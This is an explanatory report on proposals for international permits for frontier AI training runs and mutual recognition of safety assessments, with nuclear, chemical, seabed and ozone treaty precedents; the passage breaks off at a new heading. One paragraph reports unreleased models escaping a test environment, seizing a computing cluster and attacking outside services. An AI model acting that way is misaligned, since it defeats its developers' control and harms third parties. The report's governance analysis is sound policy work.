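# International authorisation of frontier AI training and mutual recognition of safety assessments

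## What an international authorisation requirement would cover

An international authorisation requirement for frontier AI training would be a rule between states under which a developer needs permission before starting to train one of the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, such a requirement exists only in proposals, and no international body can permit or forbid a training run. The subject usually also includes mutual recognition, in which each country accepts another's safety tests or approvals without repeating them. Both ideas come from older fields, including nuclear energy and aviation. Supporters worry mainly about AI-aided cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about AI systems that escape their developers' control. Sceptics answer that nobody can measure those dangers reliably before a model exists, and that a country that restrains its own companies may let a rival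 take the lead.

### From raw data to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, producing a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, which uses less computation and more human labour, they refine the base model by showing it worked examples or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They then combine the model with other software, such as filters and tools for acting on a computer, and deploy it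 internally or to customers. They continue to update it after that, usually without a new round of pre-training.

Regulators of ordinary products often wait until release, but one argument for regulating frontier AI sooner is that a model's weights could be stolen first. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, whatever a regulator later decides about its release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applied a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND and found that no AI company had reached level three, which would likely stop crime syndicates and insiders. In August 2026 IFP, a think tank in Washington, wrote that AI companies could not prevent well-resourced, state-backed groups from stealing their weights.

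The other argument concerns how companies use models internally. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies will use the most advanced systems internally first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how internal use differs from public release. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The system may have access to the company's own code and permission to launch new training runs. Outsiders see none of the usual signals, such as user complaints or press coverage. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

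In July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face. On IFP's reading, neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, concedes that the damage was minimal, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons to slow the whole industry down. The incident is good evidence for oversight before release but weaker evidence for requiring permission before pre-training, since a check between training and internal use might have worked as well.

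That distinction matters because before training there is no model to test. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will cross a regulatory size limit. They add that the information the developer can report then may be of little use for judging risk. A permit would therefore have to be based on a plan. Belfield suggests a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence on expected capabilities, information security and planned tests. Of these, an outsider can properly inspect only information security before training. Capabilities are a forecast, so a permit to train would almost certainly need a further decision once the model exists.

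### Measuring a training run

Most proposals pick out the runs they cover by the amount of computation, or compute. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) separates this total from the speed of a chip or cluster, which is a number of operations per second (FLOP/s). A rule can limit either one. Erben and colleagues give the basic formula:

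Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed actually used × time

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Developers typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of the peak, and large runs last two to four months. At 40 per cent of peak, 100,000 such chips would perform roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. They would pass 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, in about three days and 10^26 in about 29, so an authority that learns of a run only after it has started has little time to react.

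A second method estimates training compute from the model's design. Processing one piece of training text takes about two operations for each of the model's internal parameters, and the correction that follows takes about four, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × pieces of text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. According to research cited by Erben and colleagues, estimates by the two methods differ by a factor of two at most. That is accurate enough to separate large runs from small ones, but it is a problem for a run just under a legal limit. Erben and colleagues prefer the chip-based method for regulators because it reveals less about the model's design and cloud companies' records can help confirm the estimate.

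Compute has several advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders can partly check it. It tracks cost, so the burden falls on the richest companies. Across many models, more training compute has also meant better performance.

The link between training compute and capability is weakening, though. IFP estimates that training methods become more efficient by perhaps a factor of ten or more each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in two years, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Developers can also get more from a model after pre-training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning an existing model typically needs less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and the *International AI Safety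 Report 2026* mentions cases in which 1,000 examples were enough. A model can also perform better by computing for longer each time someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the existing threshold rules in September 2026 and found that every one is triggered by training compute and none by this later computation.

How to measure a training run's compute is also open to dispute. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the result could count as a run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, but they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. Continuous training raises a similar problem because there is no obvious point at which a new run begins and needs a permit.

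*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that compute thresholds, if used at all, may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for deciding who deserves closer scrutiny. That seems right for reporting duties but less suitable for a permit system. EU law has a backstop for dangerous models that the filter misses, because officials may designate a model below the threshold. A treaty that only required permission above a compute threshold would leave all training below it lawful.

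### From notification to prohibition

Proposals differ widely in the obligations they would place on a developer above the threshold. These obligations can be ranked by strictness, and the clearest way to distinguish them is by what happens if the authority does nothing.

| Obligation | What the developer must do | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Report the planned run | Training goes ahead |
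| Assessment | Document the risks and safeguards | Training goes ahead once the document is complete |
| Audit | Let outsiders check the documents, the model or the data centre | Training goes ahead |
| Authorisation | Apply, and wait for permission | Training does not start |
| Prohibition | Refrain | Training stays unlawful |

Belfield expects governments to require notice of a planned run first, then a risk assessment, and eventually prior approval of the kind that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Data-centre audits and a separate decision on release would develop alongside these requirements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends something just short of authorisation. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that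 test advanced models, would audit developers above a threshold and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Development could therefore go ahead unless the network intervened, whereas authorisation would require the developer to persuade the authority first.

One of the main disagreements in this literature is over who carries the burden of proof, and Scholefield and colleagues compare two positions. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests striking enough to justify an intervention such as a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. Current tests cannot supply that evidence, and the UK's own institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The effect of an authorisation requirement would depend heavily on the standard of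 evidence. If a treaty demanded strict proof of safety, authorisation would amount to a ban for now, which some of its advocates would welcome. If it accepted a plausible plan and a promise to test, authorisation might add little to a notification requirement.

Actors at four levels could hold these powers. Companies hold most of them now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and describes AI risk management as still largely voluntary. A company can refuse itself permission but later reverse that decision. A national regulator can compel companies to comply within its territory. In the United States, a general power to refuse was still only a draft in autumn 2026. Senate negotiators wanted one, together with a legal duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe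 models* (Stan, 2026).

A club of states could apply common limits to its own members. Amodei's plan includes a step like this, in which companies in democratic countries coordinate, with government support, on safety standards and the rate of progress. Finally, states could give powers to an international body, such as the institute network proposed by Scholefield and colleagues or the International AI Agency that Belfield sketches. Notification is the easiest duty to share internationally because receiving a report takes no decision away from anyone, while each stricter duty requires governments to give up more control.

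### Who writes the standard, who assesses, who may refuse

People often merge three jobs when they discuss an "international regulator": writing the standard (for example, which capabilities count as dangerous and how strong security must be), assessing a given developer or model against it, and exercising the legal power to refuse authorisation. Different bodies can do these jobs at different levels.

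Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, separates assessment from decision within one country. Government would set standards for the independent evaluators who examine models, and it could block the deployment, but not the training, of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei's essay of September 2026 proposes evaluators who work inside each company with access like that of employees. They would verify safety commitments and report incidents, but others would make the decision. In Belfield's scheme, standards bodies and government institutes develop the tests, institutes and other third parties carry them out, and national regulators decide. No test can certify safety, so someone still has to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable, and governments could disagree about that even if they agreed on every test result.

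Under mutual recognition, national authorities still make the decisions, and other countries give those decisions weight. Recognition can be shallow, where country B accepts country A's test results and then decides for itself, or deep, where B accepts A's approval as its own. International authorisation moves the decision to a body above both countries' authorities. Belfield's agency falls between the two because it would certify a country's regulatory system (jurisdictional certification) but leave decisions about individual training runs to the national regulator. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

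Mutual recognition suits approvals to release a model better than permits to train one. A released model crosses borders, so an approval that counts abroad saves its developer a second round of tests. A training run happens in one place, so other countries have no import to admit or refuse. If country B recognised country A's training permit, it would be relying on A's judgement that the weights are secure and that the model will not attack B's networks before its release. B's government would want to know a good deal about A's regulator before accepting that risk.

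### The fear of waiting alone

If each country could license its own developers, why involve other countries? Suppose two states, A and B, can each start a very large training run now or wait until safety methods improve. The invented numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B waits | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A trains** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

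Both states most prefer that both wait. If A is sure that B will wait, A does better by waiting too (4 against 3). If A expects B to train, A does better by training (2 against 0). Let p be the probability A assigns to B waiting. For A, the expected value of waiting is then 4p, and that of training is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Waiting is better only when p is above two thirds, so A might train even if it thinks B is more likely than not to wait. B reasons in the same way, so the two can end up in a race that neither wanted.

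Game theorists call this an assurance game. To cooperate, each state needs confidence in the other, which requires a clear promise and some way to check it. The problem would be harder if training alone were worth 5 instead of 3, because each state would then do better by training, whatever the other did. Inspections alone would not help in that case. The agreement would also need penalties large enough to bring the payoff from training alone below 4.

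The dispute over international authorisation is partly about which of these games governments are playing, and the evidence is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues list competitive pressure between states, which could lead them to neglect safety, among the reasons to prefer international agreements to domestic rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a halt to AI development, partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. IFP warns that domestic enforcement alone may disadvantage American companies against Chinese ones.

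Still, the zero for waiting alone is too pessimistic if the leading state delays only briefly. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months, and a leader can delay for part of that time without falling behind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's longer plan puts international coordination first. A longer delay requires the rival's cooperation and a way to verify it. IFP describes the technology for checking how a rival uses its chips as immature, with barely 50 people worldwide working on it by an optimistic count.

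## International permits and inspections in other fields since 1946

Governments first faced this problem of confidence with nuclear weapons. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. That year the Commission debated an American plan that was probably the strongest international permit system a major government has ever proposed, but the plan failed. States later accepted weaker arrangements for nuclear material, chemical weapons, seabed minerals and ozone-depleting gases, and proposals for AI now borrow from all of them.

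### An authority that would own the dangerous part

The American position began with five consultants to the State Department, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that inspectors could not enforce a ban on atomic bombs while each country ran its own nuclear industry. Making fuel for power and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a plant's operators intended. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and know as much as the operators. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith.

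Their answer was to change what counted as a breach. An international authority would itself run every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material, and leave safer work to nations. Nobody would then need to prove what a national enrichment plant was for, because its existence would be the violation. The scheme relied on a physical fact: without uranium there could be no chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium controlled everything that followed. (Prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, so this control point was weaker than it looked.)

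Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as delegate, presented a revised version to the Commission on 14 June. In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the authority, which would own or manage dangerous activities and license and inspect all others. Running a dangerous project without a licence would be an international crime. His main addition concerned punishment. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto enforcement action under the UN Charter, but Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which was too soon for long debate.

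### The quarrel over who goes first

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he proposed a treaty outlawing the production and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six. A committee would study how to prevent harmful uses, and the veto would stay "in any circumstances". He later called international ownership and inspection interference in states' internal affairs.

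The order of steps divided the two sides as much as the veto did. Baruch offered to stop making American bombs and dispose of the existing ones only once a control system was working. The consultants' first step was a survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would open its territory early while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified period. Gromyko's plan reversed the risk by having the United States disarm within months and then wait for a control system whose form he left vague. Vannevar Bush, a science adviser who helped shape the American position, objected to handing everything over in one step because the United States had sent its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies.

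The Soviet and American positions moved somewhat closer in late 1946. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies that November, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. On 30 December, Gromyko agreed that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority vote, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Commission adopted the American principles that day, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic visits to declared plants and proposed almost no means of finding hidden ones. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948. In 1952 the Soviet delegation proposed that prohibition and control begin simultaneously, but by then both countries had the bomb.

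A better sequence would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American officials were not eager to compromise either. According to *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005), many of them came to think that the United States could keep its monopoly, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the Soviets to need another 10 to 20 years to build a bomb. Bush and the chemist James Conant had correctly estimated three to four years, and the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence against its design, but better evidence that governments that overestimate their lead will see little reason to share control.

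### Nuclear safeguards: declare the material, then let inspectors check it

States eventually built the kind of system that the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave it most of its inspection work. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate on disarmament.

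An IAEA member that wants to build an enrichment plant must tell the agency about it and let inspectors in, but it does not need the agency's authorisation.

The checking resembles a financial audit. A state reports how much material each plant holds, receives and ships. Inspectors weigh and sample it, attach seals and install cameras. For a given period they calculate:

Unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

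The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone could possibly make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It bases each material's detection time on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon component.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
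| Highly enriched uranium, fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Inspectors can plan around these goals, and outsiders can criticise them. The criticism has some force, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the 8 kg significant quantity. Measurement error is a larger difficulty. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1 per cent in the annual balance is 80 kg. With a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it were at least about 3.3 standard errors, which is 264 kg or 33 significant quantities. At large plants the IAEA therefore relies on cameras, seals and more frequent balances as well as the annual one.

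The significant quantities have stayed the same for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. A compute threshold for AI can be defined just as exactly, but it would need frequent revision as training methods improve.

Iraq exposed the main weakness of IAEA inspections, which was their focus on material that states had declared. Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material and reported nothing missing. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme, partly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting. Iraq had used an electromagnetic method that dated from the American wartime project and that most experts thought obsolete. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states declare far more of their activities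 and inspectors may take environmental samples and visit further locations, usually at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force.

North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspectors detected the problem quickly. The country admitted them in 1992 and declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it said. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council only urged it to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council did not impose sanctions until that year, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the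 expert panel that monitored them.

Accurate inspection does not determine what governments do next, either. Inspectors who had returned to Iraq reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and later searches found no such programme.

### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has stronger provisions for dealing with hidden sites. Besides routine visits to declared plants, it allows any member to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The 41-member Executive Council of the treaty's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), can stop an abusive request only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The convention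 therefore removes the veto over inspection, which is a much smaller concession for a great power than giving up the veto over punishment, as Baruch wanted.

In a challenge inspection, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border and may then negotiate over access. Inspectors must get inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours (four and a half days) of arriving in the country. The state can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. These rules suit a chemical plant because traces of a nerve agent can survive a hurried clean-up. At a data centre, the same delay would be ample time to stop a training run and delete its records, so draft AI treaties that copy the challenge inspection need other evidence that lasts longer.

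In the convention's first 28 years no member requested a challenge inspection. Perhaps the threat of one deterred violations, but governments that publicly accused other members of keeping or using chemical weapons still chose other methods. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain invited OPCW experts to confirm which poison the attackers had used. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to Syria and later set up a team to identify those responsible for attacks there. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

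A government that challenges another to open a site for inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the site. It also risks finding nothing and being challenged in return. The history suggests that states will rarely use a right of inspection that requires them to accuse another state publicly. An inspectorate that can choose sites itself, or visits them on a random schedule, avoids that problem.

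### Permission to mine the seabed

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) comes closest to the body some people want for AI, because it grants permission. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and a 1994 agreement that in effect amended the Convention's mining rules, nobody may explore or mine the seabed beyond national waters without a contract from the ISA.

A company first needs a sponsoring state, which must be a party to the convention and is responsible for supervising the company. The company then submits a plan of work, with evidence of its finances and technical ability. An expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to the Council, which has 36 member states. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its interest groups, such as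 the big consumers of the minerals. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved.

Once the company has convinced the experts, the burden of persuasion therefore shifts to opponents, who must convince the Council. An AI treaty that copied that voting rule along with these institutions could end up with a weak form of authorisation.

The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a statement by the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. More than 40 governments support a moratorium on mining, according to the same statement. The Authority has never permitted commercial mining, because its members have not agreed on the rules. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish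 the rules. The Council missed the deadline, and it postponed the rules again at its July 2026 meeting, as Eco-Business reported in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

An obvious weakness of the sponsorship requirement is that a company can look for a lenient sponsor. Partly to discourage this, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in a 2011 advisory opinion that rich and poor sponsors have the same duty of supervision. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose plans have become the main test of the system.

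The United States never joined the convention, and a 1980 law allows it to license its own companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up such licences, and The Metals Company soon announced that it would apply through an American subsidiary. The ISA's Council asked its expert commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The two sponsored subsidiaries sued the Authority in response, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). In July 2026 the tribunal's seabed chamber issued provisional orders in the cases, the first contentious ones brought before it, but did not decide the merits.

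Meanwhile, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles applications under the American process, has certified The Metals Company's exploration application, a step towards a licence. Two conservation groups challenged the certification in court on 30 September, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Other companies have followed. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed an early stage of review in June, as Schuler (2026) reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*.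 By October the areas claimed under the American process rivalled the ISA's licences in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). The exploration leases that Tomassoni (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* are separate, because they cover federal waters, where the ISA has no authority.

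The Authority has some leverage over The Metals Company because the firm's subsidiaries want to keep their ISA contracts, but it has none over an American company that never applied to it. The convention forbids its members to recognise claims to minerals taken outside its rules, so restraining such a company depends largely on whether member states with ports, smelters and factories refuse the metal.

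### Making outsiders pay: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. The ban later covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could be exempted if it gave members data showing that it complied in full, so the restrictions pushed countries to comply even if they did not want to join.

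Suppose, for illustration, that joining costs a country 10 units a year and that its trade in the restricted goods with each member is worth half a unit. If there are n members, a country that stays out loses 0.5n units, so joining is worthwhile once n exceeds 20. The actual threshold is somewhat higher, because a new member also gives up this trade with the remaining outsiders. Each country that joins increases the loss from staying out for the rest. In the race between two states described earlier, restrictions like these would lower the payoff from training alone.

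Every UN member state has now joined the Montreal Protocol. Its limits on trade with non-members were part of the reason, but China and India stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for the restricted chemicals.

The protocol also had an unusual advantage in verification, because the gases mix into the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them without permission to enter a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising when they should have been falling. Scientists later used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after 2018.

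### Consent, vetoes and exit

These bodies have authority over a state only if that state agrees to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each built nuclear weapons without breaking it. Once a state has joined, a body's power over it depends heavily on how many other states it takes to block a decision and how easily the state can leave.

| Treaty | Decision | Who can stop it | Notice for leaving |
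|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Security Council sanctions for a breach | Any one of five permanent members | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Challenge inspection | Three quarters of the Executive Council | 90 days |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Mining plan that the experts recommend | Two thirds of the Council, with a majority in each interest group | 1 year |
| Montreal Protocol | Faster phase-out of chemicals already controlled | Just over a third of the parties voting, or half of either the richer or the developing countries | 1 year, after the first 4 years |

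States have given up the veto over inspections, permits and technical limits, but not over punishment. This makes an AI inspectorate that acts by default much more plausible than automatic sanctions. Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over punishment might have achieved little, since no vote could have forced the Soviet Union to accept a penalty short of war.

Short notice periods matter most when a state can prepare to leave while still a member. North Korea had a reactor, spent fuel and trained staff when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Barnard and colleagues had foreseen this problem and wanted a plan that would leave countries reasonably secure if it collapsed, and Baruch proposed spreading the authority's plants around the world. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement on where the largest data centres are located. Without one, a member could lawfully stockpile chips, give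 notice and start an unlimited training run three months later. The Montreal Protocol handles exit better because a country that leaves faces its trade restrictions at once.

AI would be harder to control internationally than nuclear technology in one way and easier in another. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants, so it could at least offer to hand them over. Private companies own most frontier AI, and a government would have to bind them by domestic law before it could promise anything abroad. Otherwise, a company that dislikes one licensing authority can look for another, as has happened in seabed mining. But fewer companies make the equipment that AI depends on. Belfield notes that each sensitive nuclear item on the main export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

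Software is harder to account for than plutonium. An audit may detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the plant has 8 kg less, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. A state could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few disks. Checks that work by counting therefore have to concentrate on chips and training runs, before the model exists.

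Commercial value makes restraint more expensive. The consultants of 1946 could separate dangerous plants from most of the peaceful uses they hoped for, but a general-purpose AI model is often both the product customers pay for and the source of the danger. Unlike the chemical companies regulated under the Montreal Protocol, a developer that has to wait also has no substitute to sell. Withholding chips from non-members would be a heavier penalty than the Protocol's trade limits, but only for countries that depend on members for chips. It would have little force against the United States, where the leading chip designers are based, so a permit system that began without the United States would be in much the same position as the Seabed Authority now.

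## How countries accept one another's safety certificates, 1944 to today

Since the 1940s, governments have used mutual recognition for products that can kill people when they fail, such as aircraft, pesticides and medicines. It leaves decisions with national regulators, and is usually meant to save manufacturers the cost of repeated tests. Some of these arrangements have worked for decades, while others never started. The most developed one, in aviation, did not prevent two crashes that killed 346 people.

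### Four things a country can accept

Suppose a company in country A wants to sell its electric heater in country B. B could accept test data from a laboratory in A. The laboratory measures how hot the casing gets, and B's officials treat the figure as if their own laboratory had produced it, but they decide for themselves whether the heater is safe enough.

B could also let a testing body in A check the heater against B's rules, and accept the result. The two countries' rules can be quite different, but B needs some assurance that the testing body is competent, usually through a formal check called accreditation.

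If country B accepts country A's safety certificates, A's regulator approves a heater and B lets it in without making its own decision. Because B is relying on a foreign government, it will want a minimum standard that both countries apply and some evidence that A enforces it. B might instead treat A's rules as equivalent to its own. For example, A might require an automatic cut-out where B requires a cooler casing, and B might conclude that both protect people equally well.

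| What B accepts | What the two countries must share | What someone must check | What B can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Test method and laboratory rules | The laboratory | Acceptance of the laboratory's studies |
| Testing bodies | Criteria for competence | The testing body | The body's place on an agreed list |
| Certificates | A minimum standard | A's regulator | Acceptance of A's certificates |
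| Equivalent rules | A level of protection | A's rules and their enforcement | The finding of equivalence |

Countries can most easily accept each other's rules as equivalent when those rules have a common origin. The EU and the United States, which already applied the same international shipping conventions, agreed in 2004 to recognise each other's certificates for ships' equipment (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision of 21 April 2004 on the conclusion of an Agreement*). The *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement on Marine Equipment* has an article on equivalent technical regulations. National rules on live animals and animal products differed more, so the European Community and the United States had to set up a mechanism for comparing their sanitary measures.

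All four forms depend on much the same conditions. The standard has to be stable enough to test against, and different testers have to get the same result. The receiving country has to trust whoever does the checking abroad and have the power to stop relying on them.

### Chemicals: accepting the data but not the conclusion

In 1976 American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing companies, had fabricated results in safety studies. Regulators responded with rules on how a laboratory must work, known as good laboratory practice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted similar rules. Its legally binding *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires members to accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed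 OECD test guidelines and good laboratory practice.

The laboratory must write a study plan, put one named director in charge and keep the raw data. People independent of the study check that it follows the rules. A national monitoring authority inspects the laboratory and audits studies. To give other countries a reason to trust that authority, the OECD has each national programme evaluated on site every ten years, according to its *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021). The OECD postponed all the visits due in 2020 and 2021. Between evaluations, a country that doubts a foreign laboratory can ask the laboratory's own government to inspect it.

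The original decision did not make acceptance depend on inspection. According to Government of Canada guidance, members added that condition in 1989 by requiring countries to accept data only from those with a monitoring authority. The rules are deliberately uneven for newcomers, which must accept other members' data before anyone has to accept theirs. The OECD's undated list, *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data*, shows Chile, Colombia and Iceland among the members in this position because they have not passed an evaluation. The arrangement gives a country a reason to build a competent inspectorate, and the others take no risk while it does so.

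The OECD's slogan is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". "For assessment" means that a receiving country must accept the study but can interpret the results as it likes. European regulators withdrew approval of the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because of groundwater contamination, while American regulators allowed it to stay on sale. Disagreements like this have not damaged the system, probably because it never required countries to agree on acceptable risk.

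The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) puts the net savings from its chemical safety programme at more than €309 million a year. About two thirds comes from new pesticides. Testing one costs about €21.5 million, and companies introduce about 11 a year, each in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. The OECD assumed that without the system each region after the first would refuse 35 per cent of foreign data, so that companies would have to repeat those tests:

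Yearly saving = 11 pesticides × €21.5 million × 2.5 extra regions × 0.35 ≈ €207 million

The 35 per cent is a guess based on industry surveys, though the OECD considers it conservative. The saving is proportional to it. Even at 10 per cent, the saving on pesticides alone would be about €59 million a year, against a total programme cost of about €8 million, so it seems safe to conclude that the system pays for itself.

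A stable standard can also change over time. The OECD has more than 160 test guidelines and has amended them almost every year. Since 2018 a technical committee has been able to amend them without going back to the governing Council. Every member gets the same new version, so updates do not split the system into incompatible national tests.

### The transatlantic agreement of 1998

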